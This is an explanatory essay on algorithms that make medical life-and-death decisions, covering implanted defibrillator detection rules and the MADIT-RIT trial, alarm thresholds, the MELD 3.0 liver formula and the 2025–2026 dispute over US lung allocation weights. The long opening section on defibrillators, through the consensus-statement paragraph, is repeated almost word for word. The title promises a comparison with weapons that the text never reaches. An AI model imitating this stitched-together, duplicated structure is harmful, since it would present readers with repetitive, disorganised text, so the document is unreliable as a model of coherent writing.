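# Civilian life-and-death decisions already made by algorithms, and why weapons are treated differently

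## What it means to let an algorithm decide

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) is a small battery-powered device that detects dangerous heart rhythms and stops them with electricity. A doctor places it under the skin of the chest and runs a wire, called a lead, into the heart. When the heartbeat meets certain criteria, the device delivers a shock without the approval of the patient or a doctor. Patients receive an ICD after surviving such a rhythm or because heart disease puts them at high risk of one.

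The ICD runs one of many algorithms that now take part in life-and-death decisions. An algorithm is a fixed rule or trained model that turns data about people or their surroundings into a ranking, a warning or an action. Some rank patients for donor organs, and others steer cars. In each case people have delegated a decision by letting the algorithm's output stand unless a person steps in. The ICD is a good starting point because its rules are simple enough to follow one by one and doctors have tested changes to them in large trials.

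### How an implanted defibrillator decides

The heart's lower chambers, the ventricles, pump blood to the lungs and the rest of the body. In ventricular fibrillation they quiver instead of pumping, and the patient dies within minutes unless something restores the rhythm. Ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that begins in the ventricles, may turn into fibrillation or may stop on its own after a few seconds. The ventricles also race for reasons that don't require a shock, such as exercise or atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the upper chambers. Cardiologists call these fast rhythms supraventricular tachycardias. An ICD has to distinguish them from the dangerous rhythms using only electrical signals.

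The device first measures the heart rate by timing the gap between beats, then places the rate in one of several zones whose limits a doctor has programmed. *A Cumulative Electrical Risk Score Is Associated with Appropriate ICD Therapy*, a 2026 hospital study, gives an example of current settings. Between 170 and 200 beats per minute, the ICDs recorded the rhythm without treating it. Above 200 they prepared to treat it as tachycardia, and above 250 as fibrillation.

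The rhythm also has to last. In the tachycardia zone, 30 of the last 40 gaps between beats had to be shorter than 300 milliseconds, which is the gap at 200 beats per minute. Thirty gaps of that length add up to nine seconds. Above 250 beats per minute the device checked only the last eight gaps, because at that speed the patient's circulation may already be failing.

If the rhythm is fast enough and has lasted long enough, the device can check whether it is one of the kinds that need no treatment. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* (Fleeman and Aleong, 2019) explains the usual checks. One measures how suddenly the rate rose, because ventricular tachycardia tends to begin abruptly, whereas exercise speeds up the heart gradually. Another measures regularity, since atrial fibrillation drives the ventricles irregularly and ventricular tachycardia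 is usually steady. The device can also compare the shape of the electrical signal with a stored template of the patient's normal beat. Medtronic's ICDs give each beat a match score and withhold treatment if at least three of the last eight beats reach the cutoff (70% by default). ICDs that also sense the atria can compare the atrial and ventricular rates. If the ventricles are beating faster, the rhythm began there.

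If no check stops the process, the device treats the patient. In the tachycardia zone, it often starts with antitachycardia pacing, a burst of weak pulses that can painlessly stop the abnormal rhythm, and delivers a shock if pacing fails. In the fibrillation zone, it typically skips the checks.

All of these checks can fail. *Head-to-Head Comparison of Single- Versus Dual-Chamber ICD Discriminators for Tachyarrhythmia Detection* (Gausz, Fodor and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the records of 557 patients at two Hungarian hospitals over a median of 2.4 years. Among patients whose device analysed only the ventricles, 3.2% received treatment they did not need, compared with 4.4% of those whose device also analysed the atria. The difference could easily be due to chance. Supraventricular rhythms caused all of these errors. Some had begun as suddenly as a ventricular tachycardia does. In other cases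 the device missed weak atrial signals, so it counted too few atrial beats and registered the ventricles as beating faster than the atria.

Doctors have reasons beyond pain to avoid unneeded shocks. Fleeman and Aleong cite a study in which patients who had received one inappropriate shock died at 1.6 times the rate of others, and those who had received five died at 3.7 times the rate. The shocks themselves may raise the risk of death, or they may be more common in patients with sicker hearts. A trial of 1,411 patients supports the second explanation, because repeated shocks triggered by atrial fibrillation were associated with higher mortality, while shocks from a faulty lead were not.

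### A trial that changed only the settings

The trial MADIT-RIT, whose results appeared in 2012, tested whether doctors could prevent unneeded treatment by programming the devices differently. The investigators randomly assigned 1,500 patients, none of whom had yet had a dangerous ventricular rhythm, to three sets of rules. The American College of Cardiology's summary, *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012), gives these settings and results:

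| | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 514 | 500 | 486 |
| 170–199 beats per minute | treat after 2.5 seconds | record only | treat after 60 seconds |
| 200 and above | treat after 1 second | treat after 2.5 seconds | treat after 12 seconds (2.5 from 250 up) |
| Any inappropriate treatment | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| Inappropriate shock | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| Appropriate treatment | 22% | 9% | 6% |
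| Fainting | 4.5% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| Death | 6.6% | 3.2% | 4.3% |

Inappropriate treatment fell by three quarters or more. Nearly all of that fall was in pacing, and the differences in inappropriate shocks were small enough to be chance. (Fleeman and Aleong present the trial's main result as a reduction in shocks, but it covers pacing and shocks together.)

The difference in deaths was unexpected. The percentages correspond to about 34 deaths under conventional settings, 16 under high-rate settings and 21 under delayed settings. The high-rate group's hazard ratio was 0.45 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.85), meaning that at any given time its patients died at 45% of the conventional group's rate. The delayed group's interval was 0.30 to 1.02, so the data are just compatible with no benefit. Deaths were a secondary outcome and few in number, and the American College of Cardiology's reviewers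 called the results hypothesis-generating. They also said the pacing itself might have harmed patients.

Treatment of genuine ventricular tachycardia also fell, from 22% of patients to 9% and 6%, and fainting did not become more common. Evidently, many of the episodes treated under the conventional settings would have ended on their own. This matters when counting the lives such a device saves. The 2026 review *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?* points out that stopping an arrhythmia shows that the device works technically, but not that the patient would otherwise have died.

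Slower and less sensitive settings can also leave dangerous rhythms untreated. *Failure to treat life threatening ventricular tachyarrhythmias* (2017) describes ten cases from four institutions in which properly working ICDs did not treat fibrillation in time, and five of the patients died. In nine of the ten, the fibrillation never met the programmed criteria. In seven of those nine, the rate setting followed general expert advice that no published trial had tested on that manufacturer's devices. Monkhouse and colleagues, in *When ICDs Do Not Deliver*, suspect that such deaths go uncounted because hospitals rarely read out an ICD after a patient dies. At their own clinic at Barts Heart Centre in London, 6 of the 21 devices that staff did read out had delivered no shock during a dangerous rhythm. These were selected deaths, so they are a poor guide to how often this happens among all patients.

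*2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement* (Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues, 2020) revised the expert advice on settings after reports of this kind. It describes an imbalance in the evidence, since a patient who avoids an unnecessary shock never learns of it, while each failure to treat leaves a detailed record. It therefore gives randomized trials and large registries more weight than individual cases. That seems statistically right to me, though it means accepting some deaths that a more sensitive setting would have prevented.

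## What it means to let an algorithm decide

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) is a small battery-powered device that detects dangerous heart rhythms and ends them with electricity. Some patients receive one after surviving such a rhythm, and others because heart disease puts them at high risk. A doctor places the device under the skin of the chest and runs a wire, called a lead, into the heart. When the heartbeat meets certain criteria, the ICD delivers a shock without approval from the patient or a doctor.

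The ICD's algorithm is one of many now used in life-and-death decisions. An algorithm is a fixed rule or trained model that turns data about people or their surroundings into a ranking, a warning or an action. Some algorithms rank patients for donor organs, and some steer cars. In each case people have delegated a decision, letting the algorithm's output stand unless someone steps in. The ICD is a good starting point because its rules are simple enough to follow one by one and doctors have tested changes to them in large trials.

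### How an implanted defibrillator decides

The heart's lower chambers, the ventricles, pump blood to the lungs and the rest of the body. In ventricular fibrillation they quiver instead of pumping, and the patient dies within minutes unless something restores the rhythm. Ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that begins in the ventricles, may turn into fibrillation or stop on its own after a few seconds. The ventricles can also beat fast for reasons that don't require a shock, such as exercise or atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the upper chambers (the atria). Cardiologists call these fast rhythms supraventricular tachycardias. An ICD has to tell them apart from the dangerous rhythms using electrical signals alone.

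An ICD first times the gap between heartbeats and places the heart rate in one of several zones, whose limits a doctor has programmed. *A Cumulative Electrical Risk Score Is Associated with Appropriate ICD Therapy*, a 2026 study by a hospital team, used settings in line with current practice. The ICDs recorded rhythms between 170 and 200 beats per minute without treating them. They prepared to treat rhythms above 200 as tachycardia and those above 250 as fibrillation.

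The rhythm also has to last. In the tachycardia zone, 30 of the last 40 gaps between beats had to be shorter than 300 milliseconds, which is the gap at 200 beats per minute. Thirty such gaps take just under nine seconds at most. Above 250 beats per minute the device considered only the last eight gaps, because at that speed the patient's circulation may already be failing.

If the rhythm is fast enough and has lasted long enough, the device can check whether it is one of the kinds that need no treatment. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* (Fleeman and Aleong, 2019) explains the usual checks. One measures how suddenly the rate rose, because ventricular tachycardia tends to begin abruptly, whereas exercise speeds up the heart gradually. Another measures regularity, since atrial fibrillation drives the ventricles irregularly and ventricular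 tachycardia is usually steady. The device can also compare the shape of the electrical signal with a stored template of the patient's normal beat. Medtronic ICDs give each beat a match score and withhold treatment if at least three of the last eight beats reach the cutoff (70% by default). ICDs that also sense the atria can compare the atrial and ventricular rates. If the ventricles are beating faster, the rhythm began in the ventricles.

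If no check stops it, the device treats the patient. In the tachycardia zone it often starts with antitachycardia pacing, a burst of weak pulses that can break the rhythm painlessly, and delivers a shock if pacing fails. In the fibrillation zone it typically skips the checks.

All of these checks can fail. *Head-to-Head Comparison of Single- Versus Dual-Chamber ICD Discriminators for Tachyarrhythmia Detection* (Gausz, Fodor and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the records of 557 patients at two Hungarian centres over a median of 2.4 years. Among patients whose device analysed only the ventricles, 3.2% received treatment they did not need, compared with 4.4% of those whose device also analysed the atria. Chance could easily produce this difference. Supraventricular rhythms caused all of these errors. Some had begun as suddenly as a ventricular tachycardia does. In other cases the device missed weak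 signals from the atria, so it counted too few atrial beats and registered the ventricles as the faster chambers.

Unneeded shocks are painful and have also been linked to higher mortality. Fleeman and Aleong cite a study in which patients who had received one inappropriate shock died at 1.6 times the rate of others, and those who had received five died at 3.7 times the rate. The shocks may cause the extra deaths, or they may be more common in patients with sicker hearts. In a trial of 1,411 patients, repeated shocks triggered by atrial fibrillation were associated with higher mortality but shocks caused by a faulty lead were not, which supports the second explanation.

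### A trial that changed only the settings

The trial MADIT-RIT, whose results appeared in 2012, tested whether doctors could prevent unneeded treatment by programming the devices differently. The investigators randomly assigned 1,500 patients, none of whom had yet had a dangerous ventricular rhythm, to three sets of rules. The American College of Cardiology's summary, *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012), gives these settings and results:

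| | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 514 | 500 | 486 |
| 170–199 beats per minute | treat after 2.5 seconds | record only | treat after 60 seconds |
| 200 and above | treat after 1 second | treat after 2.5 seconds | treat after 12 seconds (2.5 from 250 up) |
| Any inappropriate treatment | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| Inappropriate shock | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| Appropriate treatment | 22% | 9% | 6% |
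| Fainting | 4.5% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| Death | 6.6% | 3.2% | 4.3% |

Inappropriate treatment fell by three quarters or more. Nearly all of that fall was in pacing, and the differences in inappropriate shocks were small enough to be chance. (Fleeman and Aleong present the trial's main result as a reduction in shocks, but it covers pacing and shocks together.)

Deaths fell more than one would expect from a change of settings. The percentages correspond to about 34 deaths under conventional settings, 16 under high-rate settings and 21 under delayed settings. At any given time, patients in the high-rate group died at 45% of the conventional group's rate (hazard ratio 0.45, 95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.85). For the delayed group the interval ran from 0.30 to 1.02, so those data are just compatible with no benefit. Deaths were few and were a secondary outcome, and the American College of Cardiology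 called the results hypothesis-generating. It also raised the possibility that the pacing itself had harmed patients.

Treatment of genuine ventricular rhythms also fell, from 22% of patients to 9% and 6%, and fainting did not become more common. Evidently, many of the episodes treated under the conventional settings would have ended by themselves. This matters when counting the lives such a device saves. Stopping an arrhythmia proves that the device works technically, but *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?*, a 2026 review, points out that it does not prove the patient would otherwise have died.

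Slower and less sensitive settings can also leave dangerous rhythms untreated. *Failure to treat life threatening ventricular tachyarrhythmias* (2017) describes ten cases from four institutions in which properly working ICDs did not treat fibrillation in time. Five of the patients died. In nine of the ten cases the fibrillation never met the programmed criteria, and in seven of those nine the rate setting followed general expert advice that no published trial had tested on that manufacturer's devices. Monkhouse and colleagues, in *When ICDs Do Not Deliver*, suspect that many such deaths go unnoticed, because hospitals rarely read out an ICD after its owner dies. Of 21 patients whose devices they read out after death, 6 had received no shock during a dangerous rhythm. These deaths were selected, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens among all patients.

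Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues (2020), in *2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement*, revised the expert advice on defibrillator settings after reports of harm. They note that each failure to treat leaves a detailed record, while a patient who avoids an unnecessary shock never learns of it. They therefore gave randomized trials and large registries more weight than individual cases. This is statistically sound, but it means accepting some deaths that a more sensitive setting would have prevented.

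### What the patient agrees to, and who can switch it off

A patient who accepts an implanted defibrillator (ICD) agrees in advance to every shock that its settings will produce. Nobody asks again before a shock, when the patient may be unconscious. The patient consents to a rule, and a doctor chooses its details, ideally after discussing what the patient wants.

Patients can also withdraw their consent. A clinician can then turn off the defibrillator's shock function with an external programmer and leave the device in place. Resuscitation Council UK, in *Deactivation of implantable cardioverter-defibrillators towards the end of life* (2020), tells patients that the decision will usually be theirs, with support from the care team and, if they wish, their family. If a patient is too ill to decide and has made no choice beforehand, others may have to decide. *The Role of Palliative Care in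 the Cardiac Intensive Care Unit* summarises European guidance that doctors should raise the possibility of switching off before they implant the device, as part of informed consent.

Whether to switch off an implantable cardioverter defibrillator (ICD) becomes a pressing question when a patient is dying of something else, because the device will go on shocking a failing heart. Vicent, Salguero-Bodes and colleagues (2026), in *Operational Ethics in the Cardiovascular Intensive Care Unit*, report broad ethical and legal agreement that switching it off withdraws a treatment and is not meant to hasten death. They also want doctors to treat each battery replacement as a fresh decision. But a Dutch study cited in *Implantable cardioverter defibrillators at the end of life* found that only 35% of ICD patients who died had discussed deactivation, and 9% received shocks in their last month.

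### Ranking, warning, talking and acting

The ICD *acts*, sending a current through the heart with no person in between. So does a driverless car when it brakes or swerves. Other algorithms *rank* people, which matters most when something is scarce. A patient's place in line for a liver can determine whether that patient lives, although a surgeon still has to accept the organ and operate. Others *warn* staff, as when a hospital system flags a patient who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The warning helps only if a nurse or doctor responds. Some algorithms *talk* to people, including people in a suicidal crisis, and their effect depends on what those people then do.

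One machine can do several of these things. Many ICDs warn as well as act, because they send data to the clinic. In one trial that Fleeman and Aleong describe, 5% of patients with remote monitoring received inappropriate shocks over 27 months, compared with 10.4% of those who only came in for check-ups.

A separate matter is what people can do about the output. An *override* is a person's decision not to follow it. Writers on military technology sort machines by where the person stands in relation to the decision, or "loop", and Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, sets out the usual scheme. With a human *in the loop*, a person must carry out or approve at least one necessary step. With a human *on the loop*, the machine can do everything alone but a supervisor can veto it. With humans *out of the loop*, nobody is involved once the system is running.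 (The US Department of Defense counts a weapon as autonomous even when a supervisor can still stop it.)

Defibrillators can have a human in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop. The automated external defibrillator (AED), found in stations and gyms, analyses a collapsed person's heart rhythm through pads on the chest. In the common semi-automatic version, a bystander must then press a button to deliver the shock, which puts a human in the loop. The wearable defibrillator, a vest for patients at temporary risk of cardiac arrest, sounds an alarm before it delivers a shock. A conscious patient can hold off the shock by pressing buttons, and is therefore on the loop. The implanted defibrillator (ICD) delivers shocks without anyone's involvement, so humans are out of the loop.

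These labels are a poor measure of control. The bystander with the AED usually cannot read a heart trace, so has no grounds for disagreeing with the machine, and cannot make it shock a rhythm its algorithm has rejected. The ICD patient has no say at the moment of a shock, but agreed to the rule beforehand and can have it changed or withdrawn.

### Thresholds and how often alarms are right

An algorithm that warns or acts needs a *threshold*, the value above which it does so. Suppose that a system gives each of 1,000 hospital patients a risk score from 0 to 100 for a deadly complication, and that 50 of them really have it. The hospital could set the threshold at 60 or at 80:

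| Threshold | Alarms | True cases caught | True cases missed | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 230 | 40 | 10 | 190 |
| 80 | 63 | 25 | 25 | 38 |

*Sensitivity*, the share of true cases that the system catches, is 80% (40 out of 50) at the lower threshold and 50% at the higher one. *Positive predictive value*, the share of alarms that are true, is 17% (40 out of 230) at the lower threshold and 40% at the higher one. Raising the threshold spares staff 152 false alarms but misses 15 more patients. The MADIT-RIT trial made a similar trade when it raised the heart rate at which an ICD starts treatment.

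Positive predictive value also depends on how common the complication is. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients had it, the same algorithm with a threshold of 60 would still catch 80% of them (8 people) and falsely flag 20% of the rest (198 people), so only 4% of the alarms would be true.

The *AUC* (area under the curve) measures an algorithm's performance without reference to any threshold. Pairing each of the 50 true cases with each of the 950 other patients makes 47,500 pairs. The AUC is the share of pairs in which the true case has the higher score, so if that happens in 40,375 pairs, the AUC is 0.85. Chance would give 0.5 and a perfect system 1.0. A nurse cannot tell from the AUC alone how many alarms will be false.

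All of these figures depend on which cases the testers counted. Monkhouse and colleagues compare two studies of Medtronic's template check. One found a sensitivity of 98.6%. The other, which used atrial signals to establish which rhythms were truly ventricular, found 90%. They add that most such studies draw on patients who survived, so these studies rarely count fatal misses.

UNESCO and many other bodies hold that people should not let machines make life-and-death decisions. An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) makes such a decision whenever it delivers or withholds a shock, and patients choose to have one. Why do people accept this, and how far do their reasons apply to other algorithms that decide who lives, or to weapons?

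## How the United States ranks patients for livers and lungs

An ICD's settings affect only the patient who carries it, but moving one patient up a transplant waiting list moves others down. When a donor organ becomes available in the United States, a computer ranks the patients who could use it, and their hospitals receive offers in that order. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which Congress created in 1984, writes the ranking rules. A federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), oversees the network.

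Livers and lungs have separate *allocation scores*, numbers that set a patient's place in line. The liver score measures how close a patient is to death, while the lung score weighs that against several other goals. Since late 2025, surgeons, patients and officials have been arguing over how much each of those goals should count.

### Liver allocation before 2002

Early rules gave livers first to patients in intensive care, then to other hospital patients, and last to patients at home. Time on the waiting list also counted. *Update on Organ Allocation and Liver Transplantation* (Sandhu and Goldberg, 2025) reports that some hospitals opened intensive care units solely to get their patients organs sooner, and that some listed patients too early so that they would build up waiting time.

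In 1996 a national conference of transplant and liver specialists proposed sorting patients by the Child-Turcotte-Pugh score, which combines blood tests with a doctor's grading of two symptoms, fluid in the abdomen and the confusion that liver failure can cause. Patients with sudden liver failure had a separate category, and those with chronic disease fell into one of three groups. But two doctors could grade the same symptom differently, and the three groups hid smaller differences in severity. Waiting time also turned out not to be associated with the risk of dying on the list.

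The Institute of Medicine, a national advisory body, recommended objective medical criteria and less emphasis on waiting time. In 2002 OPTN adopted the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD), a formula that predicts death on the waiting list from blood tests. A year later, deaths on the list had fallen, and survival soon after transplant had not changed.

### The MELD 3.0 formula

The original MELD used three blood tests. OPTN added sodium in 2016, and in July 2023 it switched to MELD 3.0, which also includes albumin and the patient's sex. The University of Washington's *Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD) 3.0 for ages 12 and older* gives the formula as a sum of nine terms. The table below shows the calculation for two invented patients.

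Both patients have a bilirubin of 6.0 mg/dL, an INR of 2.1, a sodium of 130 mmol/L and an albumin of 2.5 g/dL. The man's creatinine is 1.5 mg/dL and the woman's is 1.2. Creatinine is a waste product of muscle, and women on average have less muscle than men, so these two values indicate about the same kidney function.

| Term | What the test measures | Man | Woman |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.33 if female | (correction for sex) | 0 | 1.33 |
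| 4.56 × ln(bilirubin) | a yellow pigment that a healthy liver clears | 8.17 | 8.17 |
| 9.09 × ln(INR) | how slowly the blood clots; the liver makes clotting proteins | 6.74 | 6.74 |
| 11.14 × ln(creatinine) | muscle waste that healthy kidneys clear | 4.52 | 2.03 |
| 0.82 × (137 − sodium) | blood sodium, which falls as the body retains water | 5.74 | 5.74 |
| −0.24 × (137 − sodium) × ln(bilirubin) | (overlap of the two tests) | −3.01 | −3.01 |
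| 1.85 × (3.5 − albumin) | a protein that the liver makes | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| −1.83 × (3.5 − albumin) × ln(creatinine) | (overlap of the two tests) | −0.74 | −0.33 |
| 6 | (constant) | 6 | 6 |
| Total | | 29.27 | 28.52 |
| MELD 3.0 score | | 29 | 29 |

Because the formula uses the natural logarithm, ln, of creatinine, INR and bilirubin, each doubling of one of these values adds a fixed number of points. With sodium and albumin at normal levels, that is 7.7 points for creatinine, 6.3 for INR and 3.2 for bilirubin. Values below 1 in these three tests count as 1, and creatinine above 3.0 counts as 3.0. Sodium values outside the range 125 to 137, and albumin values outside 1.5 to 3.5, count as the nearest limit. The two negative terms avoid double counting. For example, low sodium adds fewer points when bilirubin is already high.

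*Comparison of Postoperative MELD‐Based Scores in Predicting Mortality After Liver Transplantation* gives both the 2016 formula and the current one, MELD 3.0. Under the 2016 formula, the man would also have scored 29, but the woman would have scored only 27. She would also score 27 under MELD 3.0 without the 1.33 points it adds for women, so her whole gain in this example comes from those points. A second formula predicts that about 77% of patients with a score of 29 will survive the next 90 days, compared with about 83% of those with a score of 27.

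Two points can matter a lot because OPTN offers livers by score band. After the most urgent cases, a liver goes to patients with a score of 37 or more, first within 150 nautical miles of the donor hospital, then within 250, then within 500. If no hospital accepts it, the sequence repeats for scores of 33 to 36, then 29 to 32, then 15 to 28. With a score of 27, the woman would come after every suitable patient within 500 nautical miles who scores 29 to 32.

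The correction rests on good evidence of a measurement error. *Systematic Sex-Based Inequity in the MELD Score-Based Allocation System for Liver Transplantation* examined German transplant recipients who were not on dialysis. The women had lower creatinine than the men (0.94 against 1.04 mg/dL), yet their estimated kidney function was worse (52 against 69 mL/min). Sandhu and Goldberg estimated that the older scores underrated women by up to 2.4 points.

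It is less clear whether the new formula saves women's lives. *From MASLD to MELD 3.0* reports that it predicts 90-day deaths only slightly better overall, with a concordance statistic (similar to the AUC) of 0.869, compared with 0.862 for the old formula. But it would have moved 8.8% of the patients who died waiting into a higher band. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, an ethics review, cites an estimate of at least 20 fewer waiting-list deaths a year, and women's transplant rate did rise in the first three months. *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation* later found that the average chance of surviving 180 days had fallen for both sexes since the change. Comparing two periods can't isolate the formula's effect, but the result shows no sign of the hoped-for benefit.

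Part of the problem is body size, which the blood tests don't measure and MELD 3.0 doesn't account for. A donor liver has to fit the recipient, and women on the list are on average about 15 cm shorter than men. One study that Sandhu and Goldberg cite found higher waiting-list mortality among patients shorter than 166 cm, a group that includes 72% of the women.

### What the liver score leaves to people

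Some deadly conditions, most importantly liver cancer but also certain lung complications, barely show in MELD's blood tests. Hospitals can apply for *exception points* to raise the scores of patients with these conditions. Regional boards used to judge the applications, but in 2019 a single National Liver Review Board took over to make the criteria uniform. The exceptions for cancer were too generous, because these patients received transplants more often than others and were less likely to die waiting. OPTN now makes them wait six months for the extra points. Transplants for liver cancer have since declined, with no effect on deaths on the waiting list.

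*Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* treats both exception points and the sex term as departures from the idea that MELD objectively measures severity. The criticism fits exception points better, because a board that grants points for cancer is replacing the formula's score with its own judgment, while the sex term corrects an error in the prediction.

Surgeons also influence who gets an organ, because a hospital can decline any offer, which then passes to the next patient. Sandhu and Goldberg report that hospitals differ widely in how many patients with scores of 29 or more they transplant, even though every hospital uses the same ranking. Patients' chances therefore depend partly on how selective their hospital's surgeons are.

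Hospitals can also refuse organs in advance by specifying which donors they would accept for each patient. In a letter of December 18, HRSA (2025) described more than 700 active registrations, at 16 transplant centres, that accepted only donors aged 98 to 99. These patients were on the list but had practically no chance of an offer. An OPTN committee had looked into such listings in 2024, and five of the nine members it reviewed cited an April 2020 message from OPTN.

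In a letter of December 2, HRSA (2025) described another practice, "open offers", in which a hospital accepts an organ for one patient and then gives it to a backup patient. The organ procurement organisation, the regional body that recovers organs and makes the offers, typically changes the first patient's "yes" to a "no" in OPTN's computer system, so the record shows an ordinary refusal.

### The lung score of 2023

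Lung allocation used to depend on a hard geographic limit. From 2017, patients at hospitals within 250 nautical miles of the donor came first, so a very sick patient just outside the circle could lose to a healthier one just inside it. On March 9, 2023, OPTN replaced the circle with the Composite Allocation Score (CAS), which turns distance into points and adds them to points for everything else. Each patient receives a new score for every donor, out of a possible 100. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* gives the original weights and those in force since May 2026:

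| What earns points | 2023 | May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low expected survival over one year without a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| High expected survival over five years after one | 25 | 23.6 |
| Blood type that few donors match | 5 | 4.7 |
| Antibodies that rule out many donors | 5 | 4.7 |
| Height that few donors match | 5 | 4.7 |
| Age under 18 | 20 | 18.9 |
| Having donated an organ while alive | 5 | 4.7 |
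| Placement efficiency (mainly a short distance) | 10 | 15 |

MELD's coefficients come from data on which patients died. The weights in the CAS can't come from data in the same way, because no study can show how many points a child or a past donor deserves. Simulations can only estimate the effects of a given set of weights.

Early results were mostly good. The review *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026) reports more transplants and fewer waiting-list deaths, with no loss of short-term survival after surgery. Access improved for short patients, women and some patients with many antibodies, but people with blood type O and those with the most antibodies remained at a disadvantage. MedPath's *New Lung Allocation System Reduces Waitlist Deaths by 75% Since 2023 Implementation* covers a conference study of 24,368 patients led by Mary Raddawi of Columbia University.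 The study's records go back to 2015, so the abolition of local priority in 2017 and better care may account for part of the decline.

Jiang, Alderete and colleagues (2026), in *An early nationwide analysis on the continuous distribution of lung-involved multiorgan transplantation*, studied 498 patients who needed a lung together with another organ. Transplant rates rose steeply after continuous distribution began, for example from 90.5 to 172.9 per 100 patient-years for a heart and lung. Waiting-list mortality also rose in all three groups, from 8.0 to 19.4 for heart and lung, but the groups were too small to rule out chance, and the researchers describe mortality as similar before and after.

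Patients with blood type O can receive organs only from type O donors, but almost everyone can receive type O organs. Neeraj Sinha wrote in a comment to OPTN that the 2023 score dropped the priority for patients with the same blood type as the donor, and that transplants for type O patients fell more than simulations had predicted. OPTN raised the points for blood type that September, and the transplant rate for type O patients recovered somewhat.

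### Offers out of sequence

The people making the offers don't always follow the ranking. *Allocation out of sequence* is OPTN's term for offering or transplanting an organ outside the ranked order. In most cases an organ procurement organisation skips patients to place the organ faster, so someone who isn't treating any of the patients overrides the algorithm. Defenders say this keeps organs from going to waste. Halpern, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Out of Sequence in Lung Transplant*, found that lungs allocated this way were more medically complex and went to less urgent patients. That is what one would expect if staff were rescuing lungs that others would refuse, but it also means that sicker patients were passed over.

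HRSA (2025) sent OPTN a directive on February 21 about organ offers that skip patients. In a later letter, HRSA (2025) repeated its lawyers' view that the federal rule on organ wastage does not authorise procurement organisations to make such offers. That rule covers a transplant hospital that already has an organ and finds that its intended patient can't use it. After *The New York Times* reported on skipped patients, DPC (2025), a patient group led by people with kidney failure, asked HRSA in May to investigate whether the practice reduces waste.

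In October 2025 HRSA published a preliminary analysis linking a rise in lungs allocated out of sequence to the introduction of the CAS. The suspected reason was that the new score ranks patients from a wider area, so procurement staff have to deal with more hospitals and might skip down the list to save time. OPTN's board asked its lung committee, made up mostly of transplant specialists, to look for a remedy.

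According to the minutes of the committee's October 30 meeting (OPTN, 2025), the number of different hospitals among the first 25 places had risen from about 8 to 15 since the CAS began, and out-of-sequence offers were more common when that number was high. A procurement representative said that reaching the 20th place could take more than 11 hours because each hospital has 30 minutes to answer. Hospitals also sometimes accept lungs and then withdraw just before surgery.

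But most of the skipping happened near the top of the list, where staff had made few calls. An HRSA official said this might point to learned behaviour. A few procurement organisations accounted for most cases, and the time between the first and last notifications had become shorter since 2023. To me this looks more like a problem of conduct at particular organisations than a flaw in the score, though the link with the number of hospitals suggests the score made skipping more tempting.

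The committee also saw simulations that predicted a higher weight for placement efficiency would mean shorter journeys for organs, more deaths on the waiting list and worse access for type O patients. The committee opposed any change that would raise waiting-list mortality, and preferred stronger monitoring and faster ways of making offers. An HRSA official objected that the simulations might be unrealistic because actual allocation didn't strictly follow the ranking.

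### The vote on the weights

By the board's meeting on November 20, 2025, out-of-sequence allocation had fallen nearly to its level before the CAS, according to the minutes (OPTN, 2025). Some board members doubted that the improvement would outlast the scrutiny. In new simulations, deaths rose once placement efficiency exceeded 15% of the score. At 15%, with a revised distance scale, most of the harm to children and type O patients disappeared, but short patients remained vulnerable.

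The board voted 30 to 2 to raise the weight from 10% to 15% as an emergency measure. According to the minutes, every member of the lung committee was uneasy about changing the score at that point, but the committee voted 9 to 0, with 3 abstentions, to recommend this change if the board insisted on acting at once. Patient groups have since said that the committee unanimously opposed the change, which leaves out its conditional recommendation.

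Raising the maximum for distance from 10 points to 15 can reverse the order of two patients. Suppose patient A has 38 points from everything except distance and is far from the donor, earning 20% of the distance points. Patient B has 32 such points and is closer, earning 70%. Under the old weights, A leads by 40 to 39. Under the new weights, which multiply the other points by 85/90, B leads by 40.7 to 38.9, assuming the revised distance scale gives both patients the same percentages as before.

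OPTN normally publishes a proposal and collects comments before the board votes. Under the emergency procedure, the board could vote first and had up to six months after the change took effect to ask for public comment. The change lapses after twelve months unless the board adopts or replaces it. In February 2026, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), with the support of 17 other patient groups, wrote to ask when the public could comment. The new weights took effect in May, and the comment period ran from May 20 to July 3.

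Nearly 350 people had commented through the Lung Transplant Foundation's website before the deadline, many of them using its template. The total is a better measure of the campaign's reach than of public opinion, but some comments raised problems that the simulations had not covered. Donna Appell wrote to OPTN on behalf of people with Hermansky-Pudlak syndrome, a rare inherited disease that causes bleeding and, in some forms, scars the lungs. These patients often need platelet transfusions, which can produce antibodies that rule out many donors, so a lower weight for antibodies hurts them in particular. Vikram Pattanayak, who directs a tissue-matching laboratory, said he had seen no modelling of such patients.

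The two directors of the lung programme at Tampa General Hospital argued that the change was unnecessary because hospitals that don't want to travel can already filter out distant donors. They also feared for older patients with lung scarring, who already lose points for their expected survival after transplant. Sinha also questioned the design of the score, which he thought keeps rewarding hospitals for transplanting ever sicker patients. If the 15% had to stay, he wanted the points to come out of the 20 given to children.

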